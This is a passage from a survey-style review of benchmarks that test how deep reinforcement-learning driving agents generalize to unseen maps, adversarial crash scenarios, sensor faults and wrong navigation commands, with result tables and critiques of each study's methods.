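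| Method | Test success rate | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, cost subtracted from reward | 80.1% | 3.38 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 71.4% | 1.90 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 20.7% | 3.33 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 47.7% | 1.82 |
| CPO | 21.0% | 1.71 |

SAC's large lead over PPO reflects how quickly it learns more than how well it generalizes. All the methods had 500,000 training steps, a twentieth of what PPO had in the earlier experiment. The most successful agent also had the highest cost, so the success rate alone would not have shown its collisions.

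Safe driving overfit to the training maps as easily as route-following did. Agents trained on few maps had a low collision cost on those maps but a high one on new maps. Training on more maps reduced the cost on new maps, and in this experiment the Lagrangian method cut it by about half.

### Beyond the range of training

In three smaller experiments, Li and colleagues tested agents on conditions that at least one of them had not met in training.

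One agent trained at a fixed traffic density of 0.1, or about 10 cars per map, and another at densities that varied from 0 to 0.4. The fixed-density agent failed completely in dense traffic. The varied-density agent did better, even at densities of 0.5 and 0.6, which neither agent had seen in training.

Tyre grip had a similar effect. An agent that trained with a low friction coefficient of 0.6 coped better with other surfaces than one that trained at 1.0. MetaDrive's documentation suggests making the test harder by training with friction between 1.0 and 1.4 and testing with friction between 0.6 and 1.0. The simulator can also vary the car's mass, engine power, brakes and steering.

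In the third experiment, one agent trained on 300 maps of one road block each and another on 100 maps of three blocks each, so both practised on 300 blocks. Both mastered their training maps, but the single-block agent did worse on new three-block maps. It could drive each block separately but had trouble when blocks were joined.

Results on real roads were mixed. Agents trained on the generated maps drove surprisingly well in scenes from Argoverse, a dataset of recorded drives. Li and colleagues suggest that these scenes were easier than the generated maps because they came from cautious driving. On scenes from Waymo's dataset, however, training on more generated maps did not help, apparently because the generator's maps lacked something those scenes required.

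### Driver Dojo and its varied drivers

*Driver Dojo* (Rietsch, Huang and colleagues, 2022) puts more of its variety into the traffic. It runs on SUMO, an established traffic simulator, and has five scenarios: roundabouts, intersections, and entering, driving along and leaving a highway. Its generator varies the number of lanes, the curvature of the roads and the angles at which they meet. It also distorts the roundabouts, since real ones are often not perfectly round.

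Each of the other drivers has 34 behavioral parameters, including the distance kept from the car ahead, impatience, eagerness to overtake and the probability of overlooking another vehicle at a junction. The software draws 200 combinations of values in advance and assigns them to cars at random. It can also make a car ahead of the agent brake suddenly.

Rietsch and colleagues trained agents on either 100 or 10,000 levels, each a combination of road and traffic, and tested them on 2,000 unseen ones. They compared PPO with DQN and FQF, two algorithms that learn to estimate the value of each action. FQF estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. The agents chose a lane and a speed, and a conventional controller did the steering. The table gives the percentage of test drives completed after training on 100 / 10,000 levels.

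| Algorithm | Roundabout | Intersection | Highway entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 38.0 / 37.6 | 59.1 / 34.9 | 83.1 / 46.5 |
| PPO | 43.6 / 37.7 | 56.1 / 43.6 | 75.1 / 70.7 |
| FQF | 34.0 / 43.1 | 55.9 / 51.2 | 29.9 / 31.8 |

These agents drove badly. None completed more than 60% of the intersections, and DQN's crash rate there rose from 21% to 54% with the larger training set. Agents also failed without crashing. At the highway entry, FQF crashed in about one drive in ten, but most of its drives ended because it ran out of time or left its route.

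Rietsch and colleagues conclude that current RL methods fail to generalize across these scenarios. Their figures show only that the agents did poorly on unseen levels. They do not include results on the training levels, so they do not show how much better the agents did there. The effect of the larger training set also suggests that memorisation was not the problem. An agent that has memorised 100 levels should do better when trained on 10,000, yet completion fell in seven of the nine comparisons.

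Too little training is a more likely explanation. Under the published settings, each agent trains for 1 million steps of 0.2 seconds, or about 56 hours of driving. Over 10,000 levels, that averages 20 seconds per level. Rietsch and colleagues suspect that the networks were too small and that the wide variety of levels made the updates noisy. With only two training runs per agent, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

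In a separate Driver Dojo comparison on 1,000 levels, PPO did best when it chose from a few fixed settings for steering and pedals. It did clearly worse with continuous controls, or when it received an overhead image of the scene instead of numbers. A poor score on Driver Dojo may thus reflect the agent's inputs and controls as well as its learning algorithm.

Later work with far more training found the opposite trend. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained policies on road layouts from Waymo's recordings by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles. As the number of training scenarios rose from 10 to 50,000, the agent's at-fault collision rate fell from 14% to between 0.5% and 1%. Their main experiments used 20 billion steps, 20,000 times as many as Driver Dojo's. The network had only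 650,000 parameters, so varied scenes do not seem to require a very large one. The simulators and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but variety seems to help only when an agent trains long enough to learn from it.

### High reward with collisions in TorchDriveEnv

The simulated drivers in MetaDrive and Driver Dojo follow formulas, while those in *TorchDriveEnv* (Lavington, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) are neural networks trained on real driving data. At the start of each episode, a commercial online service places cars on the map in a random but realistic arrangement that accounts for the traffic lights. The service then controls how each car moves at every step, based on what the others are doing. If the agent cuts in, the car behind can brake in response, which a car replayed from a recording could not do.

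The agent sees a small picture of the scene from above and controls steering and acceleration. It trains in one set of scenes and takes its test in five others:

- A parked vehicle blocks the road.
- The agent has to yield to crossing traffic at a three-way intersection.
- An oncoming car is overtaking in the agent's lane.
- The agent has to enter a roundabout, change lanes and leave it.
- The agent has to cross intersections with traffic lights among other cars.

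Lavington and colleagues describe these as out-of-distribution tests. The blocked road and the oncoming car come closest to unexpected events. But the published results combine all five scenes, so they do not show how the agents handled those two. Such events may also have arisen in training, depending on the traffic the service produced.

The benchmark's reward at each step is

r = 1 × movement bonus + 10 × waypoint bonus − 0.05 × smoothness penalty

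The agent earns the movement bonus for travelling at least half a metre in a step, and the waypoint bonus for coming within two metres of the next point on its route. The penalty discourages abrupt changes of direction. A collision, running a red light or leaving the road ends the episode but subtracts nothing from the reward.

SAC and PPO did best of the four algorithms compared. Even the best agents kept colliding and driving off the road, no matter how high their reward, at rates that Lavington and colleagues call non-trivial. They plot these rates but do not give exact values.

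The reward allows this combination. Suppose a parked car blocks the lane and the next waypoint is beyond it. If the agent waits, it keeps its points but earns no more. If it pulls out into oncoming traffic, it earns the waypoint bonus if it gets through, and keeps its earlier points even if it crashes. Pulling out is therefore worthwhile unless the way would eventually clear while the agent waited. But CaRL, a much stronger planner, also had only a small penalty for crashes, so the reward design is probably not the whole explanation.

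Traffic in training also mattered in this benchmark. Agents that had learned to follow the road alone did not cope when other cars appeared, which were a new kind of object for them. Agents that trained among other cars drove reasonably well both in traffic and alone.

### What a generator can and cannot test

When one generator produces both the training maps and the test maps, the test maps are new samples, not novelties. Let p(s) be the probability that the generator produces scene s, and u(s) the chance that the agent succeeds in it. The test then estimates the average

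expected success = Σ p(s) × u(s)

over all possible scenes. Testing on more maps makes the estimate more precise. But a scene that the generator cannot produce has p(s) = 0, so the agent's behaviour in it has no effect on the score. MetaDrive could generate a million maps from its seven blocks without ever producing a level crossing or a deer. In the 2021 version, its generated scenes did not even contain pedestrians.

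Rietsch and colleagues acknowledge that their training and test levels come from the same distribution. Driver Dojo's sudden braking is unexpected because the agent cannot predict when it will happen, but the agent has practised for it. The benchmark contains only passenger cars, with no pedestrians or obstacles.

A generator with enough variety might still prepare an agent for many events that its designers did not foresee. An agent can memorise a single map, but with thousands of maps, a general rule such as braking for anything solid ahead is easier to learn than a separate response to each one. The rule may also work for things the generator never produced. MetaDrive's distance readings could help, since they leave out most of what makes a deer look unfamiliar. The agent that coped with denser traffic than it had met before provides some evidence for this view.

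But denser traffic is only more of something familiar, and a rule about obstacles in the agent's path would not make it slow down for a deer at the roadside. The Waymo result also suggests that more variety of one kind may not help with another.

To settle whether wider training prepares agents for unforeseen events, researchers could vary the range of events the generator produces and test agents on events that no version of it can produce. They could train one group of agents on roads with only cars, another with cars and cones, and a third with cars, cones and pedestrians, giving each group the same amount of training. All the agents would then face a deer and, in a separate test, a familiar obstacle that appears in the same place and moves at the same speed. If wider training helps, success with the deer should rise from group to group, and the gap between success with the deer and with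 the familiar obstacle should shrink. If scores rise only on generated maps, the wider generator has only added to the situations the agents have practised.

*Beyond Specialization* (2026) uses part of this design for navigation rather than road driving. Four policies each trained on maps from a different generator, one of which made mazes, and a fifth trained on maps from all four. All five were then tested on 1,000 maps from each generator. The four specialists therefore faced generators they had never encountered, which is a harder test than new seeds from a familiar one, but the fifth policy had already trained on every kind of map in the test. To find out whether its broader training prepared it for something unforeseen, researchers would have to train it on three generators and test it on the fourth.

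## Dangerous scenarios found by search in SafeBench

Randomly generated traffic rarely has the exact timing that causes a crash. If a pedestrian steps out a second earlier or later, there may be no danger, so an agent can drive through many scenes without facing a serious threat. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding et al., 2022) used search algorithms to find dangerous scenarios. The benchmark runs in CARLA, and the paper tested only deep RL agents on it.

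### Eight scenarios on ten routes

SafeBench takes its eight scenario types from NHTSA's catalogue of situations that commonly precede crashes:

- **Straight obstacle:** a pedestrian or cyclist appears in the road, usually from behind something that blocks the view.
- **Turning obstacle:** the ego vehicle finds a pedestrian or cyclist in the road while turning at an intersection.
- **Lane changing:** the ego vehicle has to overtake a slow car without hitting another car in the next lane.
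- **Vehicle passing:** the ego vehicle has to use the opposite lane to get around an obstruction, despite oncoming traffic.
- **Red-light running:** another car runs a red light and crosses the ego vehicle's path.
- **Unprotected left turn:** the ego vehicle turns left while an oncoming car goes straight.
- **Right turn:** the ego vehicle turns right with a crossing car in front of it.
- **Crossing negotiation:** the ego vehicle meets a crossing car at an intersection without traffic lights.

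Each scenario type has ten routes with different lanes, surroundings and road signs. Several scenarios resemble CARLA's standard scripted hazards, but SafeBench also searches for especially dangerous versions of them.

### How the search finds a collision

In the turning-obstacle scenario, a generator called Learning-to-Collide sets where a cyclist starts and which way they face. It samples a starting position from a probability distribution and runs the scene with a surrogate, an SAC agent that stands in for the agents under test. Suppose the cyclist in one sample reaches the crossing two seconds after the car has left, while in another the cyclist starts closer and the car hits them. The generator then makes starting positions like the second one more likely.

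In simplified form, the generator adjusts the parameters φ of its distribution q to maximize

J(φ) = E[c(x)], with x drawn from q(x; φ)

where x is the cyclist's starting position and heading, and c(x) is 1 if the scene ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. After each sample, it updates φ by

φ ← φ + α × c(x) × ∇ log q(x; φ)

where α is the step size and ∇ log q points in the direction that makes x more probable. After enough rounds, the cyclist and the car tend to arrive at the same place at the same time.

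The other three generators search differently. AdvSim changes the paths of surrounding vehicles and uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Carla Scenario Generator builds scenes from rules and tries parameter values from a fixed grid. Adversarial Trajectory Optimization moves a swarm of candidate solutions towards the more dangerous ones, within constraints based on knowledge of traffic.

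Together they produced 3,140 scenarios. Xu and colleagues ran these on four agents and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the agents crashed.

| Generator | Surrogate's collision rate before selection | After selection | Share of scenarios kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 48.9% | 78.9% | 60.1% |
| AdvSim | 62.0% | 78.7% | 73.1% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 67.0% | 77.3% | 85.5% |
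| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 73.4% | 81.1% | 82.1% |

The search method Learning-to-Collide was designed for the turning-obstacle scenario, but it made the surrogate crash in only 14% of those scenes before selection.

### The agents and their scores

The four algorithms were PPO, SAC, DDPG and TD3. All four received four numbers: the distance to the next route point, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and a signal for a vehicle ahead. Some agents also received directions, an overhead map or a front-camera image, which made eleven agents in total.

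SafeBench combines ten measures into an overall score between 0 and 1. The collision rate has a weight of 0.495. Running red lights, running stop signs and leaving the road each have a weight of 0.099. Route following, route completion and completion time have weights of 0.05 each, and three measures of smooth driving have weights of 0.02 each.

| Input | Algorithm | Score, ordinary | Score, dangerous | Collision rate, dangerous |
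|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 78% |
| Basic | SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 83% |
| Basic | TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 78% |
| Basic | PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 60% |
| Directions | SAC | 0.752 | 0.569 | 68% |
| Directions | TD3 | 0.848 | 0.590 | 66% |
| Directions | PPO | 0.628 | 0.518 | 74% |
| Overhead map | SAC | 0.840 | 0.506 | 78% |
| Overhead map | PPO | 0.731 | 0.694 | 42% |
| Camera | SAC | 0.812 | 0.504 | 83% |
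| Camera | PPO | 0.613 | 0.589 | 60% |

Route completion and speed together make up only a tenth of the weight in the score, so a car that never moved and was never hit would score at least 0.90. That is higher than any agent's score, even in ordinary traffic.

The selection of scenarios also affects the results. SafeBench used the four agents with basic input to help select the scenarios and then tested the same agents, so the benchmark contains situations in which they had already crashed. These agents had an average collision rate of 75%. The seven agents not used in the selection averaged 67%, which suggests that the scenarios are dangerous for other agents too.

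Some failures probably occurred because the agents' basic input was limited. It didn't include the position or speed of a car approaching from the side. With an overhead map, PPO's score rose from 0.655 to 0.847 in crossing negotiation and from 0.755 to 0.918 when another car ran a red light. But the map barely helped SAC, and PPO still scored only 0.393 in vehicle passing. The reward may also have contributed to the failures, since its published settings subtracted 1 point for a collision and 10 for speeding.

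### Is there a trade-off?

Xu and colleagues report a trade-off between performance in ordinary and dangerous scenarios. Among the agents with basic input, SAC scored highest in ordinary scenarios and lowest in dangerous ones. Of these agents, PPO scored highest in dangerous scenarios but below SAC and TD3 in ordinary ones.

The figures give little support for this. PPO's ordinary score was only 0.014 below SAC's, and SAC's dangerous score was only 0.001 below DDPG's. DDPG did badly in both settings. Across all eleven agents, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.03, so one score is almost no help in predicting the other. TD3 with directions had the highest ordinary score and the third-highest dangerous one.

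The better-supported finding is that an agent's score in ordinary scenarios is a poor guide to how it will do in dangerous ones. Every agent scored lower in the dangerous scenarios, but the drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.34.

Xu and colleagues also suggest that safety conflicts with completing the task, since among the agents with basic input, PPO completed the largest share of its routes but ran the most red lights. A simpler explanation is that an agent that crashes early reaches fewer red lights.

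### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

The agents trained in one CARLA town on what Xu and colleagues call random benign scenarios, not on the dangerous scenarios that the search produced. SafeBench also includes ordinary scenarios with the same eight layouts as the dangerous ones, but with CARLA's autopilot driving the other vehicles. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether the agents trained on these layouts or in other ordinary traffic.

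A driver running a red light may therefore have been a new kind of behaviour for these agents, so SafeBench probably contains some novelty. But the search also chose timings that were hard to handle, and the scores do not separate the effect of novelty from the effect of timing.

Retraining on dangerous scenarios appears to reduce crashes substantially. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) created new dangerous versions of SafeBench's eight scenario types. PPO, SAC and TD3 agents crashed in 82% of them on average. The researchers then trained an SAC agent on scenes from eight of the ten routes for each type and tested it on the other two, where it crashed in 3.1% of scenes.

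This suggests that many of the crashes were avoidable and that the agents had lacked practice. But the comparison is rough, because the 82% covers three algorithms and all ten routes. The retrained agent's overall score of 0.947 is also inconclusive, since a nearly stationary car could score about as well under SafeBench's weights. And the two test routes contained only new samples of hazards the agent had practised.

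### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search that rewards collisions can produce scenarios in which the ego vehicle has no way to avoid one. A car travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h) and braking at 6.5 m/s² needs 13 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If the generator puts a pedestrian ten metres ahead and blocks both sides, no driving policy can prevent a collision.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, built a remedy on SafeBench. They first used recorded drives to estimate the situations from which the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision. For a situation s, they defined

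V(s) = min over π of [max over t of h(sₜ)]

where π is a driving policy and h is −1 while the car keeps a safe distance and positive when it does not. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one policy can stay safe throughout. The attacking vehicle learned to create danger while V stayed in that range and to restore a way out otherwise.

At intersections in one CARLA town, an attacker trained with PPO but without that limit caused collisions in 37.5% of runs, while FREA's attackers caused them in 5% but still produced many near misses. The tested driver was a planner not trained with RL. FREA's estimate of what is avoidable changes with the training settings, and its attackers often break traffic rules.

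Another approach is to compare the tested system with a model of a careful human driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a crash against the system only if the modelled driver would have avoided it. With a driver model from a UN regulation, 88.7% of the paper's generated crashes were avoidable, about twice the share for the best rival generator, more than half of whose crashes were unavoidable by this standard.

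The result depends on the reference driver, though, and was 79.7% and 97.1% with two other models. These reference models mainly brake, so steering might still avoid a crash that they cannot. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler test based on the last two seconds before impact and the 6.5 m/s² braking rate, and describes the result as only weak evidence of a correctable fault.

A crash can be avoidable even if no real driver would behave in the way that caused it, so filtering for realism is a separate problem. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts the attacking vehicle to movements that are likely under a model of human driving. Liu and colleagues instead asked 30 licensed drivers to rate videos of their scenarios, which averaged 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility. These checks make failures more informative, but they may exclude some of the strange events needed to test novelty.

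### Sensor faults in S-RAF

A driving agent can also fail because its view of the road changes. In *S-RAF*, Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024) repeated a CARLA route with blocked or faulty cameras and lidar, errors in other sensors, bad weather and unusual traffic. For each kind of disturbance, they divided the agent's worst driving score by its score without the disturbance, so 1 means no loss. Camera noise cut the ratio to 0.24 for InterFuser and 0.001 for NEAT. LBC's ratio was 0.47, but its normal driving score was already low, at 12.5 out of 100. All three agents learned by imitation, so the results do not show how deep RL agents respond to sensor faults. A failed camera could well be new to an agent trained only with working ones, and S-RAF tests camera failure separately from traffic changes, so its effect is easier to identify than in SafeBench.

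### What newer search methods add

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the amount of simulation the search needs. It trains a model on the log of an agent's training to predict how a new test would unfold. The search can then examine thousands of predicted tests and run only the most promising in the simulator. For a deep RL agent that parks a car, 50 simulator runs found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method and 0.5 for random testing. For a SAC agent that drives from camera images, *DreamTest* found 12.2, compared with 6.8 for the best competing method.

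*DreamTest* also identifies two problems with earlier results. Some search methods start from failures in the training log and find the same ones again. The log can also be out of date, since the agent keeps learning. When the researchers reran the camera-driving agent's old tests with the final agent, 10% of the outcomes changed. They therefore count a failure as novel only if its settings differ from those of every recorded failure. This standard is much weaker than requiring a new kind of event, because moving a parked car slightly is enough to meet it.

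A search may also need a better guide than the agent's reward. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out that a well-trained agent earns high rewards almost everywhere, so rewards give little indication of where it will fail. Their method starts with the tasks that look hardest, such as heavier traffic. It then spreads later tests evenly over the remaining possibilities, because an agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. The method found failures with less than half the effort of random testing, mainly in simple control tasks.

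Crash rates under stronger attacks also need to be compared with a baseline from ordinary traffic. Otherwise, a reader could mistake basic driving errors for weaknesses that the search uncovered. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning in MetaDrive, reports that SAC, PPO and TD3 agents crashed in 18% to 23% of scenarios with ordinary recorded traffic, before the researchers added any opponent designed to cause a collision.

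Like MetaDrive's map generator, these methods cannot produce anything outside their range, so SafeBench can move a cyclist but not replace it with a deer. Liu and colleagues widened the range by having a language model choose the type, position and behaviour of the dangerous road user, based on traffic rules, driving-test questions and NHTSA's crash types. A second stage adjusts nearby cars to block the ego vehicle's view and escape routes. Their main experiments still used SafeBench's eight basic situations, and the language model drew on hazards that people had already described.

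## Situations left out of training in CARNOVEL and the wrong-command test

Two early tests in CARLA deliberately left situations out of training, which is the surest way to make them new to an agent. In CARNOVEL (2020), agents learn in a town without roundabouts or hills and then have to drive on both. The wrong-command test (2021) gives agents wrong instructions, such as to turn left at a junction with no left turn. All the agents in the original CARNOVEL study learned by imitation, while four of the five in the wrong-command test learned by RL.

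### New kinds of road

Filos, Tigas and colleagues introduced CARNOVEL in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). They objected that agents in CARLA's public challenge could train on the same scenarios they were tested on. Two imitation agents trained in Town 1 had completed almost every route in Town 2, which made the problem look nearly solved.

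In CARNOVEL, each agent learns from recordings of CARLA's rule-based autopilot in Town 1. It then attempts 27 tasks: seven with turns that are not right angles, four with hills, five with roundabouts and eleven in a busy town. Each task has ten trials with random starting conditions, so each agent makes 270 drives. A drive succeeds only if the agent reaches its destination without an infraction. The unusual turns, hills and roundabouts are new kinds of road for agents trained only in Town 1, while the busy town seems closer to a held-out factor.

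### Planning with several models

Filos and colleagues started from the deep imitative model (DIM), a planner from *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018). DIM estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a given path through a scene, then searches for a likely path that ends near the goal. In an unfamiliar scene the estimate can be badly wrong, and a single model's output doesn't show when this happens.

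Robust imitative planning (RIP) trains several such models on different random samples of the recordings. They mostly agree about scenes like those in the recordings, but in an unfamiliar scene each extrapolates in its own way. RIP measures their disagreement about a path y as

u(y) = variance over k of log qₖ(y | x)

where x is what the car observes and qₖ(y | x) is the likelihood that model k gives the path. The cautious version of RIP judges each path by its least favourable model:

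y* = argmax over y of [min over k of log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y)]

The last term favours paths that end near the goal G.

Suppose three models score two paths at a roundabout, and both paths end equally close to the goal. Higher scores (nearer zero) are better.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the central island | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
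| Around the island | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −6 |

DIM, using Model 1 alone, would drive across the island, as would a version of RIP that averages the scores. The cautious version would go around because one model gives the path across the island a very poor score. The variance is 18 for that path and 0.7 for the path around the island, so high variance can also serve as a warning.

RIP searches for its path by numerical optimisation. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from 64 paths typical of the autopilot. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it didn't work in novel ones, probably because none of the 64 paths fitted the new roads.

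### Success and infractions by task

The table gives success rates in percent, with infractions per kilometre in brackets. CIL copies the expert's controls and follows commands such as "turn left". In Learning by Cheating (LbC), a teacher with exact information from the simulator trains a student that receives only camera images. The optimistic version of RIP scores each path by the model that rates it highest.

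| Agent | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 65.7 (7.0) | 60.0 (4.7) | 20.0 (4.6) | 5.5 (11.5) |
| LbC student | 0.0 (5.8) | 50.0 (1.6) | 8.0 (3.7) | 20.0 (4.0) |
| LbC teacher | 2.9 (3.7) | 5.0 (3.4) | 0.0 (6.5) | 65.5 (2.6) |
| DIM | 74.3 (5.6) | 70.0 (6.9) | 20.0 (6.2) | 47.1 (8.5) |
| RIP, optimistic | 68.6 (7.9) | 75.0 (5.5) | 6.0 (6.8) | 50.9 (3.7) |
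| RIP, average | 84.3 (7.9) | 97.5 (0.3) | 38.0 (5.5) | 64.5 (5.9) |
| RIP, cautious | 87.1 (4.9) | 87.5 (1.8) | 42.0 (4.3) | 62.7 (3.2) |

The paper's tables label the infraction figures as thousandths, but its text reports them as plain infractions per kilometre, which fits the failure rates much better. For CIL on roundabouts, an appendix gives 3.6 instead of 4.6.

The average and cautious versions of RIP both had higher success rates than DIM in every group. The difference is clearest on roundabouts, where cautious RIP completed 21 of 50 drives and DIM completed 10. On unusual turns, the margins of error overlap. The optimistic version has the same set of models but succeeded on only 6% of roundabout drives, so RIP's advantage there seems to come from how it handles disagreement among its models, and not simply from having more of them.

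Even with exact information, the LbC teacher almost never completed the tasks on new roads. The exception was the busy town, where it did slightly better than RIP and had the fewest infractions. On the unusual turns it drove about 217 metres per attempt, twice as far as RIP, so it may have missed the turn and carried on.

CARNOVEL has no familiar road of similar difficulty for comparison, so an agent that leaves the road at a roundabout might have done the same on a sharp bend in its training town. Learned drivers can also fail on ordinary turns. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading driving models, trained mainly on recorded drives, in photorealistic closed-loop simulators. The models passed 36% of turns on average. For three models, the researchers also rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to junctions that the model normally handled, and the model then failed at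 between a fifth and a third of them.

### The detection and recovery scores

The detection score is the correlation between an agent's infractions and its model's uncertainty. It is high if the agent tends to be uncertain shortly before an infraction. Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before each crash. Disagreement among RIP's models was a useful warning, but DIM's likelihood estimate was not. The paper shows this in a plot, without a numerical score.

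This score measures how well an agent's uncertainty predicts infractions, which is different from recognising novelty. An agent might be uncertain at every unfamiliar roundabout and still drive through them all safely. It would have recognised the novelty, but its uncertainty would not predict infractions.

The recovery score is the percentage of novel manoeuvres that an agent completes out of those where agents that ignore uncertainty fail. Chance alone can raise this score. If two identical agents each complete a random half of their drives, the second will complete about half of the drives that the first failed, and so score about 50% without any ability to deal with novelty. Filos and colleagues report only that RIP had a higher recovery score than the other methods, so the success rates are better evidence.

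### Asking an expert for help

RIP still failed most of its roundabout drives. The adaptive version, AdaRIP, asks for help when its models disagree too much:

1. It chooses a path and calculates the models' disagreement about it.
2. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, it asks an expert for a path.
3. The car follows the expert's path, and the models train on the new example.

CARLA's autopilot provided the expert demonstrations. On the tasks where RIP had done worst, success rose with the number of demonstrations. The paper calls this improvement the adaptation score. Researchers outside driving have since measured adaptation in more detail.

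Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP may need many examples and may forget what it learned before. The car asks the expert for help only when its models disagree, so it will not ask if they all favour the same bad path. The expert must also know what to do and answer in time. The simulated autopilot was always available, unlike Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout. Because AdaRIP adapts by copying an expert, its results are not evidence that an RL agent could adapt by trial and error.

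### What became of CARNOVEL

*Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes DGP, another agent that learns from demonstrations, which improved on most of these results. DGP predicts several possible goals a short way ahead and uses a conventional controller to plan paths to them. It succeeded on 80% of roundabout drives, all hill drives, 76.4% of busy-town drives and 82.9% of unusual turns. Only its result on unusual turns was below cautious RIP's.

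DGP also receives a series of points along the route and fits a curve through them to represent the road. On a roundabout, these points may reveal much of the shape that the agent has never seen, so some of the improvement could come from this information.

Other researchers used the planner or its software more than the test itself. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used the software and compared its agent with RIP, and *GameFormer* (2023) used RIP as a baseline for a different planning task. The software, OATomobile, presents CARLA in a standard format for RL environments, so researchers could in principle run the test on an RL agent. But its installation instructions specify CARLA 0.9.6, and its developers tested it on Python 3.5, both now old.

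The closest deep RL results come from tests in whole unseen towns. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) reports that an agent trained in CARLA's Towns 5 and 6 succeeded on 36.6% of attempts in Town 3 and 85.6% in Town 4. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three RL agents trained in Town 2 had average success rates between 5.8% and 14.3% in four other towns. The agent with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. A new town changes many things at once, so these averages don't show which kind of road caused the failures. CARNOVEL's separate groups are more informative about this.

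### An impossible instruction

The wrong-command test keeps the town and weather familiar. In *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021) wanted to know what an agent would do if its navigation system failed, for example by losing its GPS signal or not knowing about road works.

Agents receive one of four commands: follow the lane, go straight, turn left or turn right. Each trial starts just before a T-junction in Town 1, in clear midday weather. The junction lacks a right turn, a left turn or a road straight ahead. The command is to take the missing road in half the trials and "follow the lane" in the other half, as if the navigation system had not detected the junction. Each agent completes ten trials for each combination of junction and command, for a total of 60.

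A human driver might stop before the junction or take one of the available roads, and the test accepts either. It counts a trial as unsafe if the car hits something, leaves the road or stops in the middle of the junction.

One of the five agents was LbC's imitation student, which was also tested in CARNOVEL. Another was MaRLn, from a different team, which combines RL with a separate vision network that stays fixed during RL training. Carton and colleagues trained the other three with PPO. The first received a segmentation of the scene, an image in which the simulator had correctly labelled every pixel as road, marking, sidewalk and so on. The second and third received ordinary camera images, and the third also had to learn to produce the segmentation while learning to drive.

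| Agent | Success with correct commands | Unsafe, missing road | Unsafe, "follow the lane" | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LbC (imitation) | 100% | 15 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 23 of 60 |
| MaRLn (RL) | 100% | 13 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 13 of 60 |
| Segmentation (RL) | 100% | 19 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 35 of 60 |
| Camera (RL) | 82% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16 of 60 |
| Camera with labelling task (RL) | 90% | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 3 of 60 |

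The success rates are for ordinary routes in the training town, without traffic. The segmentation agent also completed every route in a new town and new weather, but it did worst when the commands were wrong. The agent with the labelling task handled wrong commands best, although it completed only 68% of routes in the new town and weather. A perfect score on the standard test therefore did not predict how well an agent would handle a wrong command.

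The number of unsafe trials also depended on the type of junction. Across all five agents, 3 of 100 trials were unsafe where the right turn was missing, 29 where the left turn was missing and 58 where there was no road ahead. With no road ahead, LbC usually drove on into whatever was in front of it, while MaRLn more often stopped in the middle of the junction. The test counts both as unsafe, though a crash is clearly worse.

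### Why the RL agents differed

Carton and colleagues expected the imitation agent to do badly because its recordings contained no wrong commands. The RL agents had not practised with wrong commands either. They had learned by trial and error to correct their driving, but only when the command was right.

The design of the PPO agents also makes them more likely to follow a wrong command. They have a separate set of outputs for each command, and the command selects which set controls the car. The "turn left" outputs were trained only at junctions with a left turn. When the agent is told to turn left at a junction without one, the command and the place are both familiar, but the agent has not encountered them together.

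Carton and colleagues suggest that the segmentation agent relied too much on road markings. Town 1 has no markings inside its junctions, so the agent would begin a turn and then line itself up with the markings on the next road. When that road did not exist, it had nothing to steer by. The camera agents trained with blurred and partly erased images, so they may have learned to use other cues, such as the sidewalk. This is plausible, but the segmentation agent also had a different, smaller vision network. To test their explanation, the researchers proposed hiding random parts of the segmentation during training, but they did not do so in the study.

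They credit the labelling task with helping the best agent connect what it saw with its rewards. The comparison between the two camera agents supports this, since they shared the same algorithm, reward and image changes, but one agent's vision network had learned to label images before the agent began to drive, while the other's started from scratch. Because there was only one agent of each kind, chance in training could also explain some of the difference between 16 and 3 unsafe trials.

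The evidence is weakest for their view that separating vision from driving makes an agent less robust. That view rests mainly on MaRLn having 13 unsafe trials while the best agent had 3, but two different teams trained these agents in different ways.

### Ignoring commands can look like good judgement

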